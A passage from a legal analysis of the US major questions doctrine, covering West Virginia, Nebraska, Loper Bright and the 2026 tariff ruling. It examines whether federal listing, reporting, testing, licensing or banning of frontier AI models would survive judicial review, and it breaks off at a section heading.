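An ongoing political dispute also counts toward making a question major. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Court blocked the federal workplace safety agency from requiring 84 million workers to get a COVID-19 vaccine or take weekly tests. The agency had imposed the requirement while Congress and state legislatures were arguing about vaccine mandates. Gorsuch thought an agency that intervenes in such a dispute may be trying to work around the legislature. He also cited the suggestion that a president's personal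 intervention can show how much is at stake, and quoted President Obama's promise to act on climate change if Congress didn't.

The Court is suspicious of powers that no agency has claimed before. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), it considered a reading of "air pollutant" that would have required permits for millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, that had never needed one. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court expects Congress "to speak clearly" when it assigns decisions of that importance. The inference is that officials who went decades without claiming a power they would gladly have used probably never had it. That inference is fair for an old problem, such as infectious disease at work, but much weaker for a new one, because the agency had no earlier occasion to act.

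The age and place of the provision matter for a similar reason. The Court said in 2001 that Congress does not hide "elephants in mouseholes". In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used a 1944 law on preventing the spread of disease to stop evictions during the pandemic. The ban protected between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The Court called the statutory language a "wafer-thin reed" for a measure of that size.

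The eviction ban also came from an agency with no experience of housing. Roberts made the same complaint about the EPA and the electricity grid, reasoning that Congress would not ask an agency to make judgments outside its expertise. But an agency can also lose when it stays within its field. Gorsuch listed several that had, including a workplace safety agency that regulated cancer-causing chemicals at work.

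The last common sign is that Congress has considered the power and withheld it. The leading example is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as "drugs" and "devices". Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965 without giving the FDA that authority, and the agency had said for decades that it had none. Those laws are good evidence of what Congress wanted. The failed climate bills in *West Virginia* are weaker evidence, because a bill can fail for many reasons and the Congress that rejected it did not write the older statute at issue.

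Judges and commentators disagree about how many of these signs must be present before the doctrine applies. In his *West Virginia* concurrence, joined by Justice Alito, Gorsuch suggested that great political significance or billions of dollars in private spending may call for clear authorization. He considered the statute's age and the agency's past practice and expertise at a later stage, as clues to whether Congress had spoken clearly, whereas the majority had used novelty and mismatch to decide whether the case was major. Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* therefore argues that significance alone is not enough, and that the power must also be unheralded and transform the agency's role. The difference matters most for an expensive rule of a familiar kind, which would probably escape the doctrine on the majority's approach but fall under it on Gorsuch's, where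 the agency would have to rely on its past practice to show that Congress had authorized the rule.

### A constitutional safeguard or common sense

In *West Virginia*, Roberts based the doctrine on both the separation of powers and a practical understanding of what Congress intends, without choosing between them. Gorsuch and Justice Barrett have each built an account of the doctrine on a different one of these justifications, and the two accounts set different requirements for a statute.

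Gorsuch considers the doctrine a clear-statement rule. Courts have long used such rules to protect constitutional principles. For example, they will not read a law as punishing past conduct, or as removing a state's immunity from suit, unless Congress says so plainly. In his view, the major questions doctrine protects the Constitution's grant of all federal legislative power to Congress. It therefore serves part of the purpose of the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much of that power Congress may hand to others. He traces it to an 1897 case in which the Supreme Court refused to infer a power to set railroad rates from "doubtful and uncertain language". Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, praises this account and hopes the justices who have resisted it will look at it again.

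Barrett rejects the idea of a special rule. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes her concurring opinion in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where she argued that the doctrine "situates text in context", including common sense. It also quotes her best-known illustration, in which a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip may be consistent with the literal instruction, but few people would think the parent had agreed to it. Barrett added that other facts could change the answer, such as the parent having left park tickets on the counter or the babysitter having taken the children on such trips before. On her account, some of the evidence of authorization can come from outside the words of the instruction.

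The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The major questions doctrine at a crossroads* reports that Barrett objects to Gorsuch's version because a true clear-statement rule can lead a court to choose an "inferior-but-tenable" reading just because the case is important. The institute, which favors limits on regulation, sides with Gorsuch. It argues that Barrett's approach matters mainly when a text is ambiguous, and so leaves agencies plenty of room to defend sweeping programs as ordinary applications of broad words.

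Other critics doubt that ordinary interpretation can explain the cases. Shugerman (2023) found Barrett's opinion so unconvincing that it counted against her own thesis. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) objects that she seemed to use "common sense" to justify every earlier major questions decision, although each had been controversial. Gorsuch makes a similar point from the other side. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, he argues that a natural reading of the text may well have supported the agency in many of these cases, so something besides common sense must explain why it lost. Barrett has since answered that she never thought common sense alone could explain all the cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

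Some empirical research suggests that ordinary readers do not weigh the importance of a power in the way the doctrine requires. Squitieri, in *Placing Legal Context in Context*, replies that this research confuses factual context with legal context, because the "ordinary meaning" of a statute is a legal concept. This reply may well defend Barrett's account against the surveys, but it somewhat weakens her babysitter analogy. If the imagined reader knows how the Constitution divides power, the doctrine depends less on everyday common sense and comes closer to Gorsuch's view.

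### Where the two accounts come apart

Notice & Comment points out that Gorsuch and Barrett have both voted against the government in every recent major questions case. No recent decision therefore shows the practical difference between their approaches, so it has to be illustrated with a hypothetical statute.

Suppose a 1976 law lets a department forbid the sale of "any product" that could disable a power plant or waterworks until the product passes safety tests. The department has used it for valves and electrical switches. In 2027 it applies the law to every frontier model that can break into a plant's controls. Developers argue that "product" means a physical object, since other sections mention packaging and serial numbers. The court finds this argument plausible but thinks the department's reading is better, because "any" is a broad word, the statute defines products by the harm they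 could do, and the law's sponsors said they wanted it to cover inventions nobody could yet describe.

A judge who follows Barrett would treat the size of the claimed power as a reason for doubt and weigh it with everything else. If the broader reading still seemed better, the department would win. A judge who follows Gorsuch would probably ask whether Congress had clearly given the department control over a whole industry's products. General words such as "any product" would be poor evidence of that, and since the narrower reading is tenable, the department would probably lose. But Gorsuch accepts that old statutes sometimes cover situations Congress did not foresee, and he might be satisfied if Congress had written "any product, including products not yet invented" into the law itself.

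### Kagan's objection

Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters in *West Virginia*, argued that the majority had abandoned the ordinary reading of text. She did not deny that importance and common sense have a place in that reading. In her view, the agencies in the earlier cases lost on ordinary grounds, because they had strayed outside their fields and their interpretations clashed with the rest of the statute. To regulate tobacco, for example, the FDA, which may allow only "safe" products, would have had to ban cigarettes or change what "safe" means. In *Utility Air*, the EPA would have had to rewrite numbers Congress had put in the Act.

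Kagan found neither fault in the Clean Power Plan, because reducing pollution from power plants is the EPA's job and nothing in the Clean Air Act conflicted with generation shifting. She also argued that "system" is broad rather than vague, and that Congress chose the word for its breadth. Her strongest evidence was a 1977 amendment that required the best "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones. Roberts answered that the amendment was meant only to stop new plants from complying by switching to low-sulfur coal. As Kagan replied, that may explain why Congress restricted new plants, but not why the same restriction should apply to existing ones.

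She also thought the majority had exaggerated the plan's size. The power industry met the plan's national target without it, mainly by generation shifting, and the Trump administration expected its repeal to make no difference. The EPA had estimated yearly costs of $5 billion to $8 billion by 2030, against benefits of $32 billion to $54 billion. These figures make it harder to call the plan itself transformative, but they do not fully address Roberts's concern about what else the EPA could do with the same power.

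The majority denied inventing the doctrine. In *Brown & Williamson*, the Court had already described a "reason to hesitate" in extraordinary cases before accepting an interpretation that would pass in ordinary ones. Kagan read that passage as addressing only whether to defer to the FDA under Chevron. Gorsuch, concurring, added that American law is full of clear-statement rules and that the dissenters had often applied them. This is a good answer to the charge that such rules are inherently improper, but it leaves open whether the Constitution supports this one. Kagan argued that it does not, citing broad delegations by the first Congress.

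The dispute over method reflects a disagreement about how Congress works. Kagan argued that legislators use broad words because they know they cannot foresee new problems or keep up with technical ones. If courts discount those words when a problem turns out to be large, the delegation fails when it is most needed. In her dissent in *Biden v. Nebraska*, summarized in Frost Brown Todd's *Student Loan Relief Denied in 6-3 Decision by the Supreme Court*, she complained that the doctrine keeps Congress from making policy in the way it thinks best. Bartholomew (2025) notes a related worry that the doctrine will derail regulation while Congress is gridlocked. Gorsuch replies that the framers made lawmaking difficult on purpose, so that new laws would have broad support and last from one president to the next. On this view, gridlock does not entitle an agency to act alone.

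### Can anyone predict when it applies?

A more practical complaint is that agencies and companies cannot tell in advance which questions are major. Notice & Comment reports considerable confusion in the lower courts, some of which have applied the doctrine based on significance alone. A threshold of "billions of dollars" would cover many rules, since $2 billion is small in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Saito (2026), in *Major Questions, Learning Resources, and the End of Tax Regulation*, fears that "magic words" and judges' intuitions will decide whether tax regulations survive, even though people depend on certainty in tax law.

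Defenders reply that the cases have much in common. Gorsuch thought they offered plenty of guidance, and the Supreme Court's majority saw in them a recurring problem of agencies claiming far more power than Congress could reasonably have meant to give. The three conditions that Notice & Comment finds in the decisions would also exclude most everyday regulation, however expensive.

The guidance works best for extreme cases. In closer ones, much depends on how a judge describes the facts. Kagan took the mercury rule as evidence that the EPA had used trading under section 111(d) before, while Roberts concluded from the same rule that the agency had never used trading to set the limit itself. Whether a power is new depends on how narrowly a judge defines it, and the Court has given no rule for how narrow the definition should be.

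### How the doctrine fits with Loper Bright

Before 2024, courts sometimes used the importance of a question only as a reason not to apply *Chevron*. Hickman and Wildermuth cite *King v. Burwell* (2015), in which the Court declined to defer to the IRS about health insurance subsidies because the question was major. It then interpreted the statute itself and ruled for the government. *Loper Bright* made that use of the doctrine unnecessary by overruling *Chevron*.

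The doctrine still requires clear authorization from Congress. Under *Loper Bright* alone, an agency should win if its reading is slightly better than its opponent's, but in a major questions case that may not be enough. In Gorsuch's view, the agency must first have the better reading and then show that Congress was clear, so a court can reject a reading it would otherwise consider the best.

Barrett's account brings the two doctrines much closer together. The court treats the importance of the power as part of the evidence of what the statute means, and still adopts the best reading. The agency then faces one test rather than two, though that test is harder to meet when the power is large.

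Flexible statutory language has different effects under the two doctrines. In *Loper Bright*, the Court treated words such as "appropriate" as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to exercise judgment. In *West Virginia*, it refused to find a major power in a flexible word, even though section 111 expressly gives the EPA's administrator the job of determining which system is best. The HEROES Act likewise let the Secretary of Education make the changes he deemed necessary. A court may therefore defer to an agency on how it uses a modest power under such a clause, but refuse to read this kind of clause as granting a vast power.

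An agency that wants to designate AI models has to prepare for both arguments. In the "control system" example, a clause letting the department define the term would help it under *Loper Bright*. But if the department's definition covered every frontier model, a developer could still argue that Congress had delegated the details of a testing program for machinery and had not clearly delegated the power to decide who may sell AI.

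## Does the doctrine reach national security and emergency powers?

Most of the major questions cases described so far concerned domestic agencies and subjects such as power plants, housing and student loans. Officials have used other kinds of law against AI models. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models through export controls. The president's emergency economic powers are another possible basis for action. If the doctrine does not apply to statutes on defense, trade and emergencies, an agency that relies on one needs only to show that its reading of the text is the best one.

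In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court justices debated whether the major questions doctrine should exempt national security and emergency powers. The Court ruled six to three that an emergency statute did not let President Trump impose tariffs. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, so the Court left its reach unsettled.

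### Tariffs under an emergency statute

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to give the president economic tools against foreign threats. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes mainly from abroad. He may then act on transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The Act lists his powers in nine verbs, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", and the transactions it covers include imports.

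In February 2025, Trump declared an emergency over illegal drugs and put tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. In April he declared another over trade deficits and added tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs before 2025. According to The Regulatory Review, the government collected more than $200 billion from importers while the tariffs lasted.

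Small businesses and 12 states sued. The government argued that a tariff is one way to regulate imports, relying on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the Act.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, answered that a tariff is a tax and that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing. Many statutes let agencies regulate something, but the government could not name one under which the power to regulate included the power to tax. It conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. None of the eight verbs that appear alongside "regulate" in the Act allows the president to raise money. Justice Kagan added in a concurrence that the Act's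 nine verbs and eleven types of transaction make 99 combinations, and that the 98 besides regulating imports all penalize, restrict or control foreign commerce.

The government also argued that a president who may ban imports may also tax them, because a tax is milder than a ban. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue. This part of the opinion had a majority and binds lower courts, but it mostly concerns taxation, and Roberts declined to define what else the power to regulate importation includes. An order that stops foreign customers from using an American model would raise no revenue, so the government could distinguish it from a tariff fairly easily.

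### Three votes for the doctrine

Roberts applied the major questions doctrine in a separate part of the opinion. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it is a plurality opinion rather than a majority one. Roberts noted that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in half a century. When Congress had delegated tariff powers in other statutes, it had used words such as "duty" and set strict limits, such as a cap of 15% for 150 days. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, far more than was at stake in the student loan case. Roberts therefore required clear authorization, and he thought the case for requiring it was especially strong because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

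Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the government lost on an ordinary reading of the statute. She used much of the same evidence as Roberts, including the record of past presidents and the limits in other tariff laws. Gorsuch argued that she was all but applying the doctrine and invited her to reconsider it, but she declined. She still asks whether Congress would be likely to delegate a particular power, so even if the doctrine didn't apply, an agency would have to convince her that Congress plausibly meant to grant that power.

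### The argument from emergencies

The government wanted the Court to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. It had made nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where it said that such laws exist to give officials discretion to deal with unforeseen events, and that requiring specific wording would defeat that purpose.

Roberts answered that the Court had rejected this argument in *Nebraska*. He also doubted that requiring an emergency limits a president much. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis. The government maintained that courts could not review a declaration. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Gorsuch noted that a later president could use the same theory to declare a climate emergency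 and impose tariffs on gasoline-powered cars.

Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the main dissent, treated the Act's purpose as evidence that Congress had knowingly granted broad powers, rather than relying on a separate exception for emergencies. After Watergate and the Vietnam War, Congress studied the president's emergency powers and cut many of them back, but it kept the power to regulate importation. It did so a few years after President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff on most imports, which his lawyers defended in court using the same words from an older law. Kavanaugh also pointed to the Act's limits, such as reports to Congress and a default one-year duration for each emergency.

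An emergency exception has little support on the Court. Kavanaugh and the other two dissenters, Justices Thomas and Alito, had all joined the majority in *Nebraska*, and the Court had earlier used the doctrine against two pandemic measures, the eviction ban and the workplace vaccine rule. Only three justices signed the passage rejecting an emergency exception, so it is not strictly a holding, although Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it one that lawyers can use in other fields, including public health and national security. The earlier decisions still give the passage more weight than three votes would suggest.

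### The argument from foreign affairs

Kavanaugh argued for an exception to the major questions doctrine for foreign affairs, in which he included national security. He had proposed it a year earlier in a concurring opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where he wrote that the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in those fields. In his view, Congress usually wants the president to have the authority and flexibility to protect the country, so courts should give broad statutory language its full meaning.

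In his *Learning Resources* dissent, Kavanaugh tied the exception to the doctrine's two justifications. The first is the separation of powers. The Court has long let Congress delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), for example, it upheld a law that let the president ban arms sales to two countries at war. Kavanaugh reasoned that if the limits on delegation are weaker in foreign affairs, a doctrine that protects those limits has little reason to apply there. The second justification is a practical understanding of what Congress intends, and here he cited Congress's practice, dating back to the founding, of granting the president broad powers.

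He added that the Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and that two cases would almost certainly have come out differently if it had. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court held that a law authorizing "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban, though the law did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the settlement that freed the hostages, though it found no statute that specifically authorized this.

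Gorsuch explained both cases by pointing to the president's own constitutional powers. Detaining enemy fighters is a traditional part of war, which the president directs as commander in chief, and the Court in *Dames & Moore* thought the president had some independent power to settle claims with other countries. Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where Congress and the president both hold power over a subject. It does not apply at all where the president uses only his own powers. But he would not exempt every statute that a president uses for a foreign purpose. He asked whether Kavanaugh's exception would have covered the major questions cases about climate change and COVID-19, since both were global problems.

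Kavanaugh replied that terms such as "inherent" and "independent" power have no settled meaning, so Gorsuch's test would be chaotic to apply. His objection is reasonable, since judges still disagree about where the president's foreign affairs powers end. But his own test is no easier to apply to large industries, because almost all of them have foreign customers, suppliers or rivals.

### What the plurality left open

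Roberts answered Kavanaugh more narrowly than Gorsuch did. He accepted that the president has some independent power over foreign affairs and that Congress may intend to give him wide discretion in many national security matters. But he refused to exempt tariffs from the doctrine because, as the government admitted, the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. "Whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs," he wrote, one would not expect Congress to give up its tariff power through vague language.

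Whether his reasoning extends to AI models therefore depends on who holds the power in question. A decision about which models the military may use involves the president's role as commander in chief, so even the plurality might apply the doctrine lightly or not at all.

It is less clear whether the doctrine reaches export limits. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and Gorsuch cited a scholar's view that the president has no independent power to regulate or tax that commerce directly. On that view, an export limit resembles a tariff. But the president also conducts diplomacy, and Gorsuch said the two branches' powers may overlap on foreign commerce and treaty-making. A president who restricts a technology to bargain with a rival government could argue that he is using some power of his own.

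Requiring developers to get a license before selling a model in the United States would have the weakest connection to the president's powers. The steel seizure case showed that even a war abroad does not give the president control of a domestic industry.

It is also unclear whether Kavanaugh's exception would cover a domestic license, which would tell an American developer what it may sell to American customers. He stressed that IEEPA expressly concerns foreign affairs and that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. But he also thought an action could qualify despite significant domestic effects, since most foreign policy has them. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), published in the Harvard Law Review, explains why such cases are becoming more common. Presidents traditionally used the country's economic strength to influence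 foreigners, but recent administrations have cited national security as a reason to restructure the domestic economy. An agency that kept a model off the American market because foreign hackers might steal it would be doing something similar.

### Counting the justices

The Court's membership has not changed since the decision. ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026) reported in August that Alito would serve another term. After the November elections, Stanton (2026) wrote in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* that Thomas had not retired either and that Trump had appointed no justices in his second term. Democrats won a Senate majority in those elections and could block any nominee starting in 2027, so the Court's present division may last for some time.

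The justices' own opinions suggest how each would approach a challenge to an important designation.

| Justices | Under a domestic statute | Under a national security statute |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Clear authorization | Clear authorization for tariffs; other powers left open |
| Gorsuch | Clear authorization | Clear authorization, with less force if the president shares the power |
| Barrett | Most natural reading, with the size of the power as part of the context | Joined Roberts on tariffs |
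| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Clear authorization, which broad words can supply | The statute as written, without the doctrine |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading in context | Ordinary reading in context |

If an agency's reading of a domestic statute is slightly better than the developer's but the statute doesn't clearly authorize it, the agency would probably lose. Six justices accept the major questions doctrine in some form, and even if Barrett's version is only ordinary interpretation, the other five are a majority. The dissenters in *Learning Resources* remained as committed to the doctrine as before, and one of them, Kavanaugh, called himself a strong proponent.

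The agency's best chance would be to persuade two of the dissenters along with Kagan's group, since Kavanaugh does not require a statute to use specific words. He cited *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers. The statute allowed safety requirements for healthcare facilities but did not mention vaccines.

The same agency would have a much better chance under a national security statute. By Kavanaugh's count, at most three justices would apply the doctrine, and the agency could win with five of the other six. But those six can disagree about a statute's ordinary meaning. In the tariff case, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented because they thought the power to regulate importation plainly included tariffs, while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought it plainly did not. If the three dissenters sided with the government again,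 it would still need two votes from justices who ruled against it on tariffs.

Thomas may be especially unlikely to vote to uphold a domestic designation. In a dissent that no other justice joined, he argued that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign commerce, because importing goods is a privilege rather than a right. But he would not let Congress delegate the power to make rules that take away life, liberty or property, however clearly it did so, and he gave regulating trade between states as an example. On his view, a law letting an agency decide which models Americans may sell to one another could be unconstitutional even if it used the term "frontier model".

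### How others have read the decision

Lower courts must follow the majority's reading of IEEPA, but they have no binding answer on whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. The Congressional Research Service says the parts of the opinions without a majority are not binding precedent, and Kavanaugh considers the question at least open. A trial judge hearing a challenge to an AI designation could therefore adopt either side's view. The issue may return to the Supreme Court through trade law first, because Trump has reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and The Regulatory Review reports that opponents are challenging those too.

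Law firms have drawn different lessons. Arnold & Porter tells companies that foreign affairs is no longer a safe harbor for the government, though it acknowledges that the plurality thought wartime might be different. Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) is more cautious. It advises challengers to consider raising the doctrine because a majority of the justices remain willing to use it, but warns that those justices may not apply it in every case. This advice fits the votes better, because a majority accepts the doctrine but no majority has supported applying it to national security.

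Legal scholars have paid as much attention to the argument among the justices as to the tariffs. In *The Future of the "Major Questions Doctrine" and Executive Power*, Amar and Mazzone (2026) suggest that this argument may be the most lasting part of the ruling. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) expects that the decision may limit delegated power well beyond trade, but considers the doctrine's future far from settled. In *What Makes a Question Major*, Lim (2026) finds the justices' readings of the doctrine inconsistent.

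The law professor Ronald Levin argues in The Regulatory Review that the decision weakened the doctrine. Roberts and Kagan gave essentially the same reasons for their conclusions, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have ruled differently without the doctrine. Levin also thinks that Barrett, who now describes the doctrine as ordinary interpretation, supports it in little more than name.

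Levin is probably right that the doctrine did not change the result. But as Kavanaugh pointed out, the doctrine matters only when the government would win on an ordinary reading of the statute, and six justices thought the government lost on that reading, so a case like this can't show how strong the doctrine is. A better test would be a designation that easily fits the words of an old statute but gives an agency far more power than anyone had previously found in it.

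## Is designating frontier models a major question?

Whether a designation raises a major question depends mostly on the consequence attached to it. Writers seem to disagree widely, but they often have different consequences in mind.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to approval regulation, under which a developer needs permission to train or release a model. LawAI calls it plausible that choosing which systems count as "frontier", and so face extra scrutiny, is a major question. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, make the same suggestion, but only for "certain regulatory contexts". *Constitutional Collision*, an article by the law firm MBHB, lists a major questions inquiry among the hurdles for the Trump administration's national framework on AI. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine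 and AI regulation* (2023), two former Federal Communications Commission officials concluded that nobody knows whether the doctrine would apply, because the Court set only vague standards for recognizing an extraordinary case. They expect every company that dislikes a rule to call its own case extraordinary.

### The argument that it is major

Mark and Scher cite private investment in AI, which passed $100 billion in 2024 alone, as evidence of economic significance. That figure is large by the standard of past cases. Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, reads *Biden v. Nebraska* as confirming that an economic impact of $50 billion is enough. The largest sums so far come from the 2026 tariff case, in which the government valued the trade agreements at stake at $15 trillion, according to *The Constitutional Price of Tariff Diplomacy*, an analysis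 by another law firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec. Three Supreme Court justices thought those stakes dwarfed the ones in earlier major questions cases.

The major questions doctrine concerns the size of the power an agency claims, so heavy investment in AI does not by itself make designation a major question. Banking is worth trillions, but a rule about the layout of a loan form is a small rule. An agency can also argue that a designation reaches very few firms. The final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and to expensive modifications of them. But those few firms have customers everywhere, which weakens the argument. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it wrote to one company, and users all over the world lost access. A more useful measure is how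 much a designation makes developers and their customers spend or give up, which nobody can estimate until the agency specifies the consequences of designation.

AI policy is also politically contested. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the White House as opposing AI regulation while shaping the industry by intervening in individual companies. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, complains that President Trump has taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. Londoño (2026) makes much the same complaint in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

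However, they mainly dispute who may keep a model off the market and by what standard. The category itself is less controversial. LawAI notes that industry and government have mostly agreed that the law should treat the most advanced systems as a distinct group. Some developers would go further. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that shortly before the June restriction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have power to block the release of dangerous models, with protections against political favoritism. A developer would therefore struggle to show that a list or a reporting form settles a major national controversy.

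The power is new as well. Rozenshtein describes the June restriction as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented. But any regulation of a new technology is new in this sense, and the government restricted software and computers long before frontier models. In the 1990s its list of controlled munitions included encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as an academic project, sued over the license requirement. Export rules of the same period defined supercomputers by their operations per second, and officials had to raise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up. Both examples concern exports, so they would do little to support an agency that wants to decide which general-purpose software American companies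 may sell to American customers.

Congress has not enacted a law on frontier models. The Supreme Court held similar inaction against the EPA in *West Virginia*, but in that case Congress had repeatedly rejected cap-and-trade for carbon, while the main frontier AI bills have stalled without being voted down. A developer has better evidence against one specific power. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, because, as Rozenshtein explains, the controls had not traditionally covered such use. The bill weakens an agency's claim that it already has this power, but it is irrelevant to an agency that only wants to see test results.

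An agency might reply that Congress uses broad words on purpose. The two Brookings writers, who helped negotiate the Telecommunications Act of 1996, recall that its ambiguities were essential to getting the votes. That supports the agency's argument for the 1996 Act, but a Congress that passed a statute decades before frontier models existed can't have left the question of licensing them open as part of a bargain.

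Finally, Mark and Scher argue that no agency has "specific and exclusive authority" over AI capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. That is true, but the Court has never required exclusive authority. In *West Virginia*, it objected that the EPA lacked expertise in running the electricity system. The Commerce Department has relevant experience. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates frontier models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered theirs since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes giving the government coercive power over models.

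Other agencies have settled roles in their own fields. Mark and Scher accept that the Federal Aviation Administration may be able to regulate AI in aircraft, and Bullock notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has some power over deceptive advertising that uses AI. Brookings fears that a judge might apply the doctrine even to an FTC case that held developers to their voluntary safety commitments. This seems too pessimistic, because the FTC routinely pursues companies that mislead the public. The lack of an established AI regulator would count heavily against the FTC only if it claimed the power to decide which models are too capable to release.

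### One list, five consequences

Suppose that in 2027 a federal department lists ten models from five developers under an old statute about domestic commerce whose words plausibly, but not clearly, cover AI models. Throughout this comparison, the list and its criteria stay the same, and only the consequence of being listed changes.

If the department only publishes the list, the doctrine should not apply. The agencies that lost the leading cases had all tried to control what people did or to move large sums of money. The case most like publishing a list is *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), where the attorney general issued only an interpretation of a drug law. But he had concluded that strict federal rules covered the drugs used in physician-assisted suicide, so doctors could expect him to enforce those rules. The department would claim much less power by publishing a list that imposes no duty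 and carries no threat of enforcement.

Reporting would probably not cost much. If each of the five developers spent $10 million a year, the total would be $50 million, a thousandth of the $50 billion that Capozzi takes from *Nebraska*. They could also still train and sell whatever models they liked. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report to the government, under a statute that critics thought he was misusing. According to Mark and Scher, nobody challenged the order before President Trump rescinded it. The lack of a challenge proves little about the law, but it suggests that developers could tolerate reporting.

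The department's main difficulty may be the rest of the statute. If the word "equipment" covers a model in the section on reports, it normally covers a model in the sections on inspections and licenses too. The EPA had this problem with "air pollutant" in *Utility Air*, and in *West Virginia* the Court likewise considered everything the agency's theory would allow. If the statute provides for licenses as well as reports, a developer can argue that even a modest reporting rule depends on a reading with major consequences. A reporting rule is therefore safest under a statute that authorizes little besides reporting.

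Mandatory testing is the hardest of the five to classify. If developers must run tests and hand over the results, but may release a model whatever the results show, the duty is like reporting but costs more. It also resembles the EPA's limits on individual plants before the Clean Power Plan. A department's usual work seems to matter more than the number of people affected, since the Court blocked the workplace vaccine rule but upheld a vaccine rule from a department that already set safety conditions for healthcare facilities. A department that had tested industrial software for years could probably add the ten models, but one that had tested only boilers would have more trouble, especially if its tests delayed releases by months. If a model has to pass the test before release, the rule is in effect a licensing system.

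Under a license requirement, the department can refuse permission. Mark and Scher describe a regime that could stop a developer before it trains a model, releases the weights, or gives customers online access. The paperwork might cost no more than testing, but the department would decide how capable a model Americans may use, much as the EPA would have decided how much coal power they should have. The railroad case of 1897 is also closely comparable. The law required "reasonable and just" rates, and the Interstate Commerce Commission claimed that this allowed it to set the rates itself. The Court noted the billions of dollars invested in railroads and the millions of passengers who used them each year, and it demanded "clear and direct" language.

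Agencies can license products in industries worth billions when Congress has written the licensing system into law, as it did for the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs and the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. The department in this example has only a general statute, so it would almost certainly lose. According to Just Security, courts are likely to stop any AI permit system that lacks plausible statutory backing. The major questions doctrine would also defeat some systems whose backing is plausible.

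A ban on the listed models would be harsher still. The Clean Power Plan would have cut coal's share of the country's electricity by less than a third, whereas the ban would remove all ten models from the market. A ban can still be a minor exercise of power if the reason for it is narrow. If one of the models leaked its users' passwords, a consumer safety agency with power over defective products might order it off the market like any other defective product. An agency would claim far more power if it banned all ten models for being too capable.

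### An order against one company

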